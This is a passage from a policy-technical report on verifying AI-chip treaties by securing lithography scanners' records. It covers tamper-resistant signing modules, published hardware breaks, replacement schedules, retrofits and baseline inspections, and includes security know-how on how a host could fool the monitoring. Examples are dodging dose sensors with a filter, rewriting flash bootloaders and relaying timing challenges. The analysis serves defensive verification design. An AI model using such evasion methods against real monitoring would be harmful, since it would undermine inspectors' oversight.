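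The agreement should treat a single alarm as an equipment fault unless the examination finds signs of entry. Otherwise, honest hosts would have good reason to reject sensitive modules. Repeated alarms at one fab should lead to an inspection, because a host might trigger them deliberately to create gaps in the records.

### Why seals and encryption are not enough

Nuclear inspectors have traditionally put seals on monitoring equipment and used cryptography to protect its data. Johnston, Timmons and Warner (2007), in *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering*, argue that this isn't reliable when the inspected state owns the site. Their team had studied hundreds of seals over 15 years and found a quick way to open every one with simple tools and then restore or replace it without detection. Better training and inspection could counter most of the attacks, but few security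 programmes were willing to pay for them.

An ordinary seal has to preserve the evidence of an attack until an inspector arrives, and the attacker can erase that evidence or fit a counterfeit seal. Johnston and colleagues prefer "anti-evidence" seals, which hold a secret that disappears if someone tampers with them. A counterfeit fails because the attacker doesn't know the secret. A module that erases its signing key when someone tampers with it works in much the same way, since a correct new signature shows that the key is still there.

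They make four objections to relying on standard cryptography:

- A state might have the mathematicians and computers to break it.
- Someone who enters the equipment can take the key or change the data before the equipment protects them.
- The host already knows what its own instruments measured, which gives it material for working out the key.
- The calculations are too heavy for small, cheap processors.

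The second objection is the most serious for a scanner. The last is now much weaker, because even a small processor can sign every wafer's record. Modern signature methods are also designed to stay secure when the attacker knows the messages, although a future mathematical advance could still break one of them.

Their alternative replaces each digit of the data using a new random table, then erases the table. In their example, four successive tables turn 1663 into 2807, so the two sixes become different digits. A host that broke in later could recover how each table replaced one digit, but not how it would have replaced the other nine. To change a recorded digit, the host would have to guess the new digit's replacement from nine possibilities. Its chance of changing all four digits successfully would be 1 in 9⁴, or 1 in 6,561.

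Protecting future data is harder because the unused tables are still in the equipment. A secret two-byte number determines the order in which the equipment uses them, and the equipment erases this number if it detects an intruder. Johnston and colleagues say the erasure takes about two microseconds. But if the equipment misses the intrusion, the host can falsify all later data.

The tables take up to 16 bytes for every byte of data. If a scanner produced a one-kilobyte record for each of its 2.4 million passes a year, the tables would take up to about 38 gigabytes, and that much storage is cheap today. The verifier also needs copies of the tables and could use them to forge records, which is a bigger problem for a treaty. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't suit checks by third parties.

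Ordinary signatures can protect old records in a similar way. The module could create a new key every day, sign the new public key with the old private key, and erase that private key. A host that broke into the module on Friday could not then rewrite Thursday's records. Sending records promptly to the verifier, as at the test-ban stations, would also help.

Johnston and colleagues still recommend using seals as one part of a system. A seal on a door can't show that someone drilled through the wall, but *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) describes enclosures that reveal damage anywhere on their surface. One method is to use anodised aluminium, because cutting its thin oxide layer exposes the bare metal underneath. Such materials need no power, so they keep working if the battery fails. But normal work can also scratch them, and an inspector may not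 be able to see the back of a fixed cabinet.

Seals and marked enclosures are most useful against large-scale cheating. If an inspector has a 5 per cent chance of noticing each attack, a host that tampered with 100 scanners would have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent, chance of being caught at least once. The chance falls to 5 per cent if the host needs to tamper with only one scanner.

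## How long can a module withstand the machine's owner?

A scanner may stay in use for 20 years or more, and its owner could spend all of that time trying to extract the signing key from its secure module. Nobody has tested a module in a scanner for nearly that long. The closest evidence comes from other devices that attackers could keep at home or in a laboratory, such as games consoles, security keys and banks' secure modules. Some lasted more than a decade, and others failed within months.

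A verifier should worry most about a class break, an attack that, once found, works on every device of the same design. A host might spend years and millions of dollars breaking its first module, then use the same attack on all of its scanners.

### The public record

Microsoft released the Xbox One in November 2013, and its security processor kept attackers out for more than twelve years. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes the first break of the processor's fixed start-up code, which the researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented in 2026. He used a fault attack, which disturbs a chip so that it makes mistakes, and needed custom hardware and up to millions of automated attempts. The vulnerable code contains only about 19 kilobytes of instructions and had been heavily reviewed. Microsoft can't patch it because it is part of the silicon. According to Pure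 Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived Xbox One Receives Its First Major Hack* (2026), the attack works only on the 2013 model and not on the later One S or One X.

Infineon's secure chips, which are common in passports, security keys and TPMs, had a flaw that went unnoticed for even longer: 14 years and about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, all at the top two of the five levels for resistance to attack. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, used the flaw to extract signing keys by measuring a chip's electromagnetic emissions. The equipment cost about €10,000, and an attacker needed a few minutes with each device and then about a day of computing. As far as Roche knew, the flaw affected every Infineon security chip that used the company's cryptographic library.

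The RP2350, a small processor from the British company Raspberry Pi, lasted less than five months. Raspberry Pi launched it in August 2024 with defences against fault attacks, and offered $10,000 to the first person who could extract a secret from it within a month. Nobody did, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports four successful entries, all of which needed physical access to the chip. Two of the fault attacks could be fixed only by a new version of the chip. A later paper by the winners and other researchers, *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), describes five ways to defeat the chip's secure boot.

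Server processors have also proved vulnerable. A scanner's logging program could run inside the encrypted compartments of confidential computing, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, broke these compartments on recent Intel and AMD server processors by observing the traffic between the processor and its memory. Their equipment, built from second-hand parts, cost under $1,000, whereas earlier research had put the cost at around $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and could then sign false attestations. The Hacker News' *New TEE.fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) reported the attack in October 2025, less than two years after Intel launched the processors. Intel has indicated that an update can't fix the memory encryption on existing chips.

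Intel and AMD do not claim to protect these compartments from someone with physical access, and they expect the data centre to do so. In a scanner, that job would fall to the host. An encrypted compartment could still make remote attacks harder, but the verifier shouldn't rely on it to keep a key from the machine's owner.

High-grade security modules have the best record. According to *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook (Anderson, 2020), the IBM 4758 was the first commercial product to receive the highest US certification for tamper resistance. Anderson and a group of students tried hard to break it between 2000 and 2005 but never found a way through its hardware. There also appears to be no public break of the hardware in its modern successor, the IBM 4770.

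Anderson's group extracted keys from the 4758 by sending it a series of permitted commands that its banking software handled badly. The module's certificate had covered only the hardware. According to CERT-EU's *A Hardware Security Module is found not immune to hacking* (2019), researchers went further with a module that had a lower certification, using software flaws to extract all of its secrets and install unauthorised firmware that a later update would not remove. The manufacturer, Gemalto, has since patched the flaws.

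A scanner's module could run much simpler software than a bank's. Anderson explains that many of the 4758's weaknesses came from having to work with older equipment, and that card companies kept demanding new functions. A scanner's module would need few commands beyond those for signing a record and reporting its condition, and would never need one to export a key.

### Why the dates can mislead

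Someone may have broken a module before the first public break. A state that had broken another country's modules, or its own under an agreement, would have good reason to keep quiet. In 2016 the director of the FBI argued that the agency could not unlock a gunman's iPhone without Apple's help. The FBI then used a service from Cellebrite, a forensics company. Anderson reports that this service later turned out to exploit a flaw in the phone's fixed start-up code.

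An attacker can also steal a module's key without attacking the module. Anderson cites documents leaked by Edward Snowden that describe how the British intelligence agency GCHQ obtained the keys for millions of SIM cards by hacking the systems the manufacturer used to load them. A scanner's module should therefore generate its signing key internally, so that no factory computer has a copy.

Elapsed time is also a poor measure of effort. The Infineon flaw existed for 14 years, but Roche's project took about two, with long pauses. Roche did most of the early analysis at the start of 2022, gave up in the summer of 2023, started again in early 2024 and had a working attack by 21 March. A full-time team that began in 2010 might have found the flaw a decade before it became public.

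The Xbox may have lasted so long partly because hackers had little interest in it. Kotaku (2026) notes that the rival PlayStation 4 outsold it two to one and that hackers had broken the PlayStation's protections by 2016. Microsoft's design was probably stronger, but hackers also had a bigger audience for their work on the more popular console.

A scanner's host would have far more to gain than these researchers. The thousand hidden wafers discussed earlier would give about 12,000 working AI dies even at a low yield. At an assumed price of $5,000 each, the dies would be worth $60 million, or 3,000 times the RP2350 prize.

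A chipmaker would also already have most of the equipment, because it uses the same instruments to find out why its own chips fail. Anderson says that a focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire circuits, rents for about $100 an hour, and that skilled reverse engineers are now harder to find than equipment. One of the RP2350 winners used a standard failure-analysis technique on a type of memory that engineers widely considered highly secure, although the technique recovered only the combined value of each pair of cells. The Infineon security chips that Roche lists range from the 90- to the 28-nanometre generation, and a host that makes 7-nanometre chips would have instruments for much finer structures.

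Attacks also get cheaper while a module stays the same. In 2001 Anderson wrote that no known technology could make a smartcard resist a skilled and determined attacker. By 2007 defences had improved, and an attacker could expect to spend a year and more than a million dollars without being sure of success. By 2020 attackers were catching up, and Anderson expected the cost of cloning a card to fall to tens of thousands of dollars and perhaps to thousands.

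In 2001, Anderson also advised on the defences of a secure chip whose designers tried to block every attack they knew about. About eight years later, a colleague recovered keys from it with a light detector made for amateur astronomers, using an attack that did not exist when the chip was designed. A module fitted to a scanner in 2027 might have to resist attacks developed as late as 2047.

The published attacks are biased in ways that make modules look weaker than they are. Researchers seldom write about attacks that failed, so the record probably leaves out many designs that held. Most attackers could also buy spare devices and ruin them. Roche first practised on a smartcard with a similar chip, because it let researchers choose the secret key. If the verifier counted every scanner module, a missing one would be suspicious. This would help only if the host couldn't buy the same model elsewhere.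 A special design could prevent that, but outsiders would probably have tested it less than a commercial one.

### What AI adds

Most of this record comes from human work, but AI has since become very good at finding some of the same kinds of flaw. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms and Anthropic's researchers reviewed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, and judged 90.6 per cent to be real flaws.

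One flaw in wolfSSL's cryptographic library, which runs on billions of devices, could have let an attacker forge certificates. wolfSSL has fixed it. A similar flaw in a scanner or in the verifier's software could let a host pass off a fake module as genuine without extracting any key.

Makers of security modules rarely publish their source code, but AI can also analyse compiled programs. The security company Binarly (2026) reported that an AI agent using its tools had found a flaw in compiled code that people had already found by hand. Rediscovering a known flaw is weaker evidence than finding a new one, but it shows that keeping source code secret protects less than it used to.

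Withholding the best models would not solve the problem either. Schneier notes in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone can use.

AI has also found mathematical weaknesses. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* presented improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature method, and on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reports that each result cost about $100,000 and that the attack on HAWK halves its effective key strength.

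Halving a key's strength in bits reduces the number of attempts needed to break it to its square root. At a trillion attempts a second, an attack that needs 2¹²⁸ attempts would take about 10¹⁹ years, while one that needs 2⁶⁴ would take about seven months. Neither of Anthropic's results threatens a product in use, because nobody has deployed HAWK and the full AES cipher has more rounds than the version in the attack.

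None of this work involved drilling into a module or measuring its emissions, so its effect on physical security is less clear, although AI could help attackers analyse measurements or plan experiments. The effect on software is more direct, and the 4758 failed because of flaws in its software. The manufacturer can run the same AI tools before it seals the module, and a small program with few commands should be much easier to check than an entire scanner. But the manufacturer has to find the flaws before the host does, and better tools may appear after the module enters service.

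### The odds of lasting 20 years

Suppose that a design has the same probability p of suffering a class break each year. Its chance of surviving for n years is:

survival = (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5 per cent, the chance of surviving 20 years is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The results depend heavily on p:

| Yearly chance of a class break | Survives 10 years | Survives 20 years | Survives 30 years |
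|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 55% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 21% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 4% |

The 5 per cent figure is an assumption that can't be confirmed from the public record, though it is compatible with the longest-lasting devices. At that rate, a design would have a 54 per cent chance of lasting twelve years, as the Xbox One did, and a 49 per cent chance of lasting fourteen, as the Infineon library did. But it would have only about a 2 per cent chance of failing within five months, as the RP2350 did, so 5 per cent is probably far too optimistic for cheap chips like that one.

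Anderson's group attacked the IBM 4758's hardware for five years without success. That is encouraging evidence that the module can withstand a university team, but much weaker evidence that it could withstand a state for several decades. Even a design with a 45 per cent chance of failing each year would survive five years about one time in twenty.

The yearly risk may also change. If it stayed at 5 per cent for ten years and then doubled because of better AI or laboratory equipment, the module's chance of surviving 20 years would fall from 36 to 21 per cent. Under most of these assumptions, relying on one module for a scanner's whole life would be unwise for an agreement.

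### Replacing modules before they fail

The verifier could replace each module with a new design every five years. At a 5 per cent yearly risk, each design would have a 23 per cent chance of a class break while in service, since 1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23.

Over 20 years, the chance that at least one design breaks while in use is 64 per cent, whether the verifier keeps a single design or replaces it every five years. Replacement does, however, shorten the time a broken design stays in service. Counting the year of the break as lost, a verifier that never changed the module could expect to lose 7.8 years of reliable records out of 20, compared with about 2.8 years with a new design every five years.

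This calculation assumes that nobody tells the verifier about the break. After a public break, the verifier could replace the modules immediately, so regular replacement mainly protects against a host that keeps a break secret.

Replacing a module with a newer model may not remove its weaknesses. The Infineon flaw was in a shared software library and persisted through several generations of chip, so replacing an old Infineon chip with a newer one could have left the same weakness in place. Anderson says one of the 4758's successors changed little except for bug fixes. The verifier would want a replacement with new code and new circuits, perhaps from another manufacturer. New hardware can resist an attack that worked on the old version, as later Xbox models did.

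Replacing the module every five years would be a fast schedule for treaty equipment. *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System* (Finker, Moeslinger and Rocchi, 2016) explains that the IAEA's surveillance cameras used technology from around 2007, entered service in 2010 and would need successors from 2025, when the technology would be about 18 years old. The agency wanted the next system to last at least ten years. Replacing a module might be cheaper than replacing a whole camera, but a scanner agreement would also have to cover the cost of testing a new design every five years.

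A module's certificate can expire before its defenses fail. NIST's *Certificate #4558*, for one version of the IBM 4770, had the same September 2026 end date as the old standard, although nobody had broken the module. An agreement should specify in advance whether a module with an expired certificate can stay in service, or hosts and verifiers might argue about it for months.

The verifier could also stagger the replacements. With 300 modules, technicians could replace 60 a year. Two or more designs would then be in service at any time, and a class break would affect only some of the scanners.

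If each scanner has two modules that both sign, as a safeguard against false alarms, the modules could also have different designs. If each design has a 5 per cent chance of being broken each year, the chance that both are broken within five years is 0.23², or about 5 per cent. Over 20 years without replacement, it rises to 41 per cent. These figures assume that the two designs fail independently, which would not be true if both makers used the same cryptographic library. A host that had broken one design could also disable the other module and forge records during the week in which one signature is allowed.

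Even a public break would take time to repair. Roche contacted Infineon on 19 April 2024, and the company confirmed 14 weeks later that it had a working patch. When Roche's company, NinjaLab, published the results, it knew of no certification for the patched version. If a scanner's modules needed new hardware and technicians could replace ten a week, a fleet of 300 would take another 30 weeks. One scanner can make the passes for a thousand hidden wafers in about fifteen days. The verifier would therefore need an emergency plan, such as stocking approved modules of another design or having inspectors watch the scanners until the replacements arrived.

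### Separate keys

Giving each module its own key forces the host to repeat the attack on every module, though it does not stop a class break. How much this helps depends on how long each attack takes. Roche's attack needed a few minutes with the device and about 24 hours of computing, so extracting 300 keys in sequence would take about 300 days on one computer. Roche thought that further engineering could cut the computing to less than an hour per key, which would reduce the total to about twelve days. Using several computers in parallel would shorten it further.

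An attack that destroys the module would be more of a problem for the host. Anderson notes that such attacks are usually of little interest when every device has a different key. A scanner's host could still use the extracted key to sign false records on an ordinary computer, but it would have to produce an intact module whenever an inspector visited. The verifier can't check remotely whether the module is intact, because a computer with the stolen key could answer its challenges.

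### Protecting earlier records

Changing the key every day and erasing the old one, as suggested earlier, protects the records that the module signed before a break. Cryptographers call a signature scheme with this property forward-secure. One way to build it is to start with a random secret, or seed, and update it each day with a hash function:

tomorrow's seed = H(today's seed)

The module calculates each day's signing key from that day's seed, then erases both. Nobody can run a good hash function backwards, so a host that stole the seed on day 2,000 could not calculate the keys for days 1 to 1,999. It could still calculate every later key by running the function forwards.

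The verifier can store one 32-byte hash instead of thousands of public keys. Before the scanner enters service, the module can calculate all the daily public keys and arrange their hashes in a tree, combining them in pairs and hashing each pair until one hash remains. Twenty years contain about 7,300 days, which fit in a tree with 2¹³, or 8,192, places. Each signature then comes with 13 hashes, or 416 bytes, to show that its key belongs to the tree.

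The erasure has to work. Anderson describes a security module that had used the same master keys for so many years that traces of them remained in its memory even after a restart. Changing the key often should reduce this problem. Researchers have also recovered supposedly erased data from Flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. Designers can reduce that risk by keeping the seed out of Flash.

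Even with forward security, the verifier must also work out when the module was compromised. If an inspector finds signs of tampering, the verifier would have to doubt every record made since the last clean inspection, unless other evidence dates the compromise more precisely.

Prompt reporting to the verifier also protects earlier records. Once the verifier had a record's hash, the host could not change that record unnoticed, even with every key. This reporting needs very little data. If the module sent only a 32-byte hash for each wafer's pass through the scanner, a machine making 2.4 million passes a year would send about 77 megabytes. The full records could stay at the fab until someone needed to inspect them.

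### Signatures that resist quantum computers

In the long term, a sufficiently large quantum computer could also break today's common signature methods by calculating the private key from the public one, so the host would not have to touch the module. Erasing old private keys would not help, because the host could recalculate them from the old public keys. It might then forge records from years earlier, unless the verifier had already stored hashes of the originals.

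Some high-grade hardware already supports signature methods designed to withstand this attack. The US manufacturer Thales TCT announced in August 2026 that one of its security modules had passed validation with two such methods, ML-DSA and LMS.

The security of LMS depends only on the strength of a hash function. It uses a tree of keys, each of which can safely sign only one message, so the maximum number of signatures is fixed when the module creates the tree. With 2²⁰ keys, a scanner working at full speed and signing once per wafer would run out after about 159 days. Signing once per lot of 25 wafers would make the same tree last almost eleven years. The largest standard tree has 2²⁵ keys and would last about 14 years at one signature per wafer.

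A module that signs with LMS must never use a one-time key twice, because two signatures made with the same key can give a forger enough information to create a third. A host might try to force it to reuse a key by cutting the power or restoring an old copy of the module's memory. The module would therefore need a counter that could not go backwards, and ordinary backups of its keys would be unsafe.

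ML-DSA has no such limit and is easier to manage. Its signatures are larger than today's, at up to about 4.6 kilobytes, but one per wafer would add up to only about 11 gigabytes a year. ML-DSA's security depends on the difficulty of certain problems involving lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. HAWK also uses lattices but relies on a different problem, and the AI attack on HAWK does not break ML-DSA. The attack does show that AI can find weaknesses in newer mathematics that experts have missed.

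A cautious designer could have the module sign each record with both methods, so that a forger would have to break both. The extra computing would be small for a module with many seconds between wafers. Replacing modules regularly would also let the verifier change algorithms without sending new cryptographic software to modules in the field.

### Taking modules to a laboratory

The verifier could also remove a few modules at random each year and examine them in a laboratory, replacing each with a certified spare. Suppose the host has compromised 30 out of 300 modules and the verifier takes ten. The chance that the verifier misses all 30 is:

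270/300 × 269/299 × … × 261/291 = 0.34

So the verifier has about a 66 per cent chance of taking at least one compromised module. If the host has compromised fewer modules, the verifier has to take many more to get the same chance:

| Compromised modules out of 300 | 10 removed | 30 removed | 90 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 3 | 10% | 27% | 66% |
| 1 | 3% | 10% | 30% |

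Repeating the removals raises the chance of taking a compromised module, if the compromised modules stay in service. With three compromised modules and 30 removals a year, the chance of taking at least one over five years would be about 80 per cent. The verifier would have to choose the modules at short notice and collect them before the host could swap a damaged one for a clean spare.

These figures hold only if the laboratory recognises every compromised module it examines. If it recognised only half of them, the 66 per cent chance would fall to about 40 per cent. The laboratory should be good at detecting attacks that require drilling or cutting, since the host would have to repair the damage well enough to pass a close examination. But Roche's attack required only a sensor near the chip and left the chip's own package intact. A host could use a similar attack on a bare security chip soldered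 to a control board, and the laboratory might find nothing wrong with the chip.

A sealed module would be safer in this respect, because the host might have to open the enclosure to get a sensor close enough to measure the signal. But if the host could measure it from outside, neither the tamper sensors nor the laboratory would help, and the host could keep using the stolen key until the verifier replaced the module.

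## Could scanners already installed be retrofitted?

Chipmakers already own hundreds of scanners that can print AI chips, so if only new scanners had a root of trust, an agreement would miss most of the relevant machines for years. Engineers could probably retrofit many of these scanners to sign their records, but some with older electronics would need new hardware. Someone would also have to check that the host had not altered the machine before the retrofit.

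### The machines already in fabs

*TWINSCAN* (Timings, 2021), a history published by ASML, dates the company's main scanner designs. ASML shipped its first two-stage scanner in 2001, its first immersion machine in 2004 and the first of its faster NXT series in 2008. Chipmakers were ordering production-ready EUV machines by 2016. The oldest immersion designs are about 22 years old, and the first production EUV machines about ten. ASML upgrades machines in the field and had refurbished 100 of its two-stage scanners by 2021, so one scanner can contain parts from several periods.

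ASML delivers about 130 immersion scanners in a typical year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. At that rate it would deliver 1,300 in ten years, but the total for the past decade is probably lower because Chinese demand has grown quickly. Using sales data from the five largest makers of chip equipment, the US House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese purchases from them rose 66 per cent between 2022 and 2024.

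Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute estimate that China has several hundred immersion scanners. They count 129 immersion scanners among the 374 DUV machines that ASML shipped worldwide in 2024, and estimate that Chinese firms bought about 70 per cent of those 129, mostly models in the NXT:1980Fi class. The House Select Committee also found that most of the immersion scanners shipped that year went to China.

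A retrofit programme in China would therefore deal mainly with immersion scanners, many of them only a few years old. In Taiwan or South Korea, it would have to include EUV machines as well as the other scanners that chips made with EUV still need for many of their layers.

### Four possible retrofits

Nobody appears to have published costs or downtimes for retrofits of this kind, so the last two columns are rough guesses.

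| Retrofit | What it would show | Access needed | Downtime | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software update that signs the log | The log has not changed since signing, unless the host has copied the key | Remote connection or a service visit | Hours | Almost none |
| Secure module in the workstation | Approved workstation software assembled the record | Electronics cabinet | About a day | Tens of thousands of dollars |
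| New control boards with a built-in root of trust | Approved firmware processed the dose and timing signals | Inside of the machine, board designs, calibration tools | One to three weeks | Hundreds of thousands of dollars or more |
| Sealed external unit | When the laser fired and how often | Laser beam or synchronisation cable | Hours to a few days | Tens of thousands of dollars |

A software update would be the quickest retrofit, since ASML already issues regular patches, but the signing key would need secure storage. If it were kept on an ordinary disk, anyone who controlled the host computer could copy it and sign false records. A newer workstation might already contain a TPM that could hold the key, but the Sun computers in older scanners probably don't. Even with a TPM, someone would have to visit the fab to confirm that the chip responding to the verifier was inside the scanner and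 not in another computer.

Adding a secure module to the workstation would solve the storage problem. Some old workstations may have no suitable slot, so replacing the whole computer might be easier. But the module would sign whatever the dose board and other subsystems reported, even if it was wrong.

New control boards would provide much better evidence about dose and timing, but would be the most disruptive option. ASML would have to design them for each generation of scanner, with the same connectors and timing as the originals. After installing them, engineers would recalibrate the machine and print test wafers, and the chipmaker would probably repeat its quality checks before resuming production.

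The downtime could cost more than the boards. A scanner working at full speed makes 6,600 passes a day, enough for about 66 finished wafers. Assuming each wafer sells for $10,000 and no other scanner can take over the work, a day of downtime costs about $660,000 and two weeks cost about $9.2 million.

Replacing the entire control system would be even harder to justify. Fedasiuk and Torres value the roughly 90 machines that China bought in 2024 at $5–7 billion, or $56–78 million each. Zhang and Huang estimate that the controls account for almost a third of a machine's cost, which would put a new control system at roughly $19–26 million.

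A sealed external unit with its own light sensor, clock and signing key would avoid the old computers, and the verifier could build it. Ideally, a partly reflecting mirror would send the sensor a tiny share of the laser beam. Reading the trigger signal from the synchronisation cable would be easier, but the host could generate that signal without firing the laser, or fire the laser with a signal from elsewhere.

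An EUV machine produces its light by firing a laser at 50,000 tin droplets a second. The light travels through a vacuum, where it would be awkward to add a sensor, so the external unit could monitor the laser instead.

The external unit could not identify which mask was in the machine, but it could detect when the host left wafers out of the log. The best first step may be to combine it with a secure module in the workstation. The module would sign the description of each job, and the verifier would compare the jobs with the external count of laser pulses. New control boards could follow when the old ones failed or the scanner was due for a major upgrade.

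### What a software update can't fix

Secure boot depends on a first piece of code that the host can't change, but an older control board may start from a rewritable flash memory chip. ASML does not publish which of its boards start this way.

Suppose ASML sends the board a new bootloader that checks the signature of everything it loads. The host could attach a programming tool to the Flash chip and overwrite that bootloader with one that skips the check and reports the approved hashes. The board has no earlier code that could detect the change. The host could defeat another software update in the same way.

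The board also has no secure place to store a secret. If ASML put a signing key in the Flash memory, the host could read it out with the same tool. Encrypting the key wouldn't help, because the board would need another key to decrypt it, and that key would be in the same memory.

Some servers have a separate security chip that holds the main processor in reset while it checks the start-up memory. Engineers could add a similar chip to an old control board, which would be cheaper than designing a new board. But the host could cut the chip's connections and start the processor without the check, so the board would still need a tamper-responding enclosure around both chips.

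### Timing the answer

Researchers have looked for ways to check old processors without a protected key. One approach, timing-based software attestation, relies on how long a processor takes to answer a challenge.

The verifier sends the board a random number. A small routine reads the board's memory in an order determined by that number and mixes everything it reads into a checksum. A host that has altered the program can keep a clean copy elsewhere and redirect any read that would reveal the alteration, but the malicious routine then has to check every address before reading it, which takes time.

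Suppose the board's processor runs at 200 megahertz and each read takes 20 cycles, so ten million reads take one second. If the extra check adds two cycles to each read, the altered board needs 1.1 seconds, and a verifier in the same room can easily measure the difference. With one megabyte of memory, the chance that ten million random reads miss any particular byte is about 1 in 14,000.

The method works only if nobody can write a faster routine. If a routine did each read in 18 cycles, the host could add the two-cycle check and still answer in exactly one second. Raising the processor's clock speed by 10 per cent could also make up for the time the check adds.

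An even simpler attack is to forward the challenge to another computer. A machine 20 times faster would finish in 0.05 seconds and could delay its answer to match the board's expected time, so the verifier can't run this test reliably over the internet. An inspector would need to disconnect the board from the scanner, check its clock and connect to it directly. A hidden processor on the board could still defeat the test.

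Timing could therefore help an inspector check an old board during maintenance, particularly if its memory is hard to read otherwise. It would not show what ran the next day or give the board a key for signing later records. It is also unsuitable for FPGAs, whose behaviour depends on a circuit configuration rather than a sequence of instructions.

### Machines altered before the retrofit

A retrofit can also make an altered scanner look trustworthy. Measured boot records whatever is present, so if the verifier takes its reference values from a scanner that the host has already altered, later checks will pass as long as the alterations stay the same.

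The verifier can avoid some of this by getting reference values from ASML. It could then detect changed programs, but not every changed part. For example, the dose board described earlier multiplies the energy signal by a constant of 0.03. The host could leave the program and the constant alone and put a filter over the energy sensor that halves the light reaching it. Every hash would still match, but the scanner would record 15 millijoules per square centimetre when the wafer received 30.

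Malicious firmware might also survive the retrofit. Many boards rely on their existing software to install an update, and altered software could report success without installing anything. Engineers could avoid this by writing to the memory chips directly or fitting new ones.

Some scanners have already been altered, although the known changes seem intended to improve production rather than falsify records. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* relays a Financial Times report on upgrades to the NXT series, which includes the NXT:1980 models common in China. SMIC and other state-backed chipmakers have reportedly added wafer stages, optical parts, sensors and control subsystems from outside ASML's normal supply. Some parts come from dismantled scanners abroad, and others from suppliers operating in legal grey areas. Independent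 engineers, including former lithography specialists, install and calibrate them.

The chipmakers want better speed, stability and overlay. Overlay matters most in multi-patterning, because each extra exposure is another chance for the layers to be misaligned.

These upgrades would cause several problems for a verifier. ASML has no reference values for another company's control subsystem. Because parts from dismantled scanners are traded, a host could own genuine control boards that are not on any register. China also has engineers who have already replaced the kinds of parts that a cheating host might want to replace.

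An upgrade could also make estimates of a fab's capacity too low. If a scanner went from 275 to 330 wafers an hour, its yearly maximum would rise from about 2.4 million passes to 2.9 million. The extra passes would be enough for around 4,800 more finished wafers a year.

### What a baseline inspection would have to check

Before fitting a module, inspectors would need to establish what was in the machine. A thorough inspection would include:

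- Parts. Inspectors would compare every board, sensor and laser component with ASML's build and service records, and look for additions that appear in neither.
- Firmware. They would read each memory chip and FPGA configuration with their own equipment and compare the contents with ASML's copies.
- Settings. Machine constants vary between scanners, so inspectors would check them against the service history and against fresh measurements.
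- Sensors. An independent light meter at the wafer's position would reveal a filter or a false calibration constant.
- Cables and ports. A small device on a cable could rewrite messages, and an unused service port could let the host change firmware after the inspectors left.
- Performance. Test wafers would show the scanner's real speed and overlay. Results much better than the model's specification would suggest an undeclared upgrade.

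None of this would reliably find a malicious circuit inside a chip. Inspectors could take a few boards to a laboratory and leave new ones in their place, but they couldn't examine every chip in every scanner.

Inspecting a large fleet might be manageable. If one person could inspect a computer in two hours, a team of four would need about 15 hours, or two working days, for the 30 computers in a scanner. A third day would allow time for the sensors and test wafers. At that rate, ten teams could inspect 300 scanners in 90 working days. Heavily modified machines would take longer.

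The teams should install and seal the new equipment during the same visit. If they sealed it a month later, the host would have had a month to undo whatever they had checked.

Inspectors would also need a rule for scanners with parts not supplied by ASML. They could insist on original parts, which would provide clear reference values but might make the scanner less productive. The host would resist this demand, and export controls might prevent ASML from supplying the parts. Inspectors could instead examine the unofficial parts and record their firmware as the new baseline, but they would then depend on their own audit of equipment whose maker might refuse to help. If nobody could understand a scanner well enough, it might have to stop making advanced chips or work only with an inspector present.

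### Who could do the work

ASML is the obvious candidate to do the retrofitting because it has the designs, software signing keys, service records and calibration tools, and has upgraded scanners in customers' fabs for decades. The House Select Committee says chipmakers depend on equipment makers for maintenance and can't keep their production lines commercially competitive without a continuing relationship with them.

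Scanners are due for maintenance about every six months, so a fleet of 300 would need around 600 visits a year. If the retrofit kits were ready, engineers could install the simpler ones during these visits and reach every machine in about six months. This would interrupt production much less than separate visits would.

The engineers who modify scanners in China could probably install hardware too. But they would lack ASML's signing keys and official reference values, and a verifier could hardly accept a baseline prepared by people who work for the host. They could still do the manual work while inspectors watched and made their own measurements.

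Fitting an external unit to the laser would require the laser manufacturer's help. Cymer, which makes light sources for ASML's scanners, is based in California. Fedasiuk and Torres point out that parts like these could give the United States legal authority over Dutch-made machines. A retrofit in China might therefore need permission from both the US and Dutch governments.

### Servicing rules and the MATCH Act

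Export rules already limit what ASML can do in China. The Netherlands restricted some advanced DUV machines in 2023 and widened its controls in September 2024. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML can carry out basic maintenance but not upgrades that improve performance beyond narrow limits. A secure module shouldn't make a scanner faster, but a new control board might, so regulators would probably need to make an explicit exception for verification equipment.

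Repairs are already hard to tell from upgrades. A new wafer stage may restore a worn scanner to its original accuracy or make it better than when it left the factory. A verifier's baseline measurements could help regulators tell the difference by showing how the machine performed before and after the work.

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a US bill introduced in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment in China. If they didn't, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). The original bill would have banned servicing immersion scanners already installed at SMIC, Huawei and three other Chinese chipmakers.

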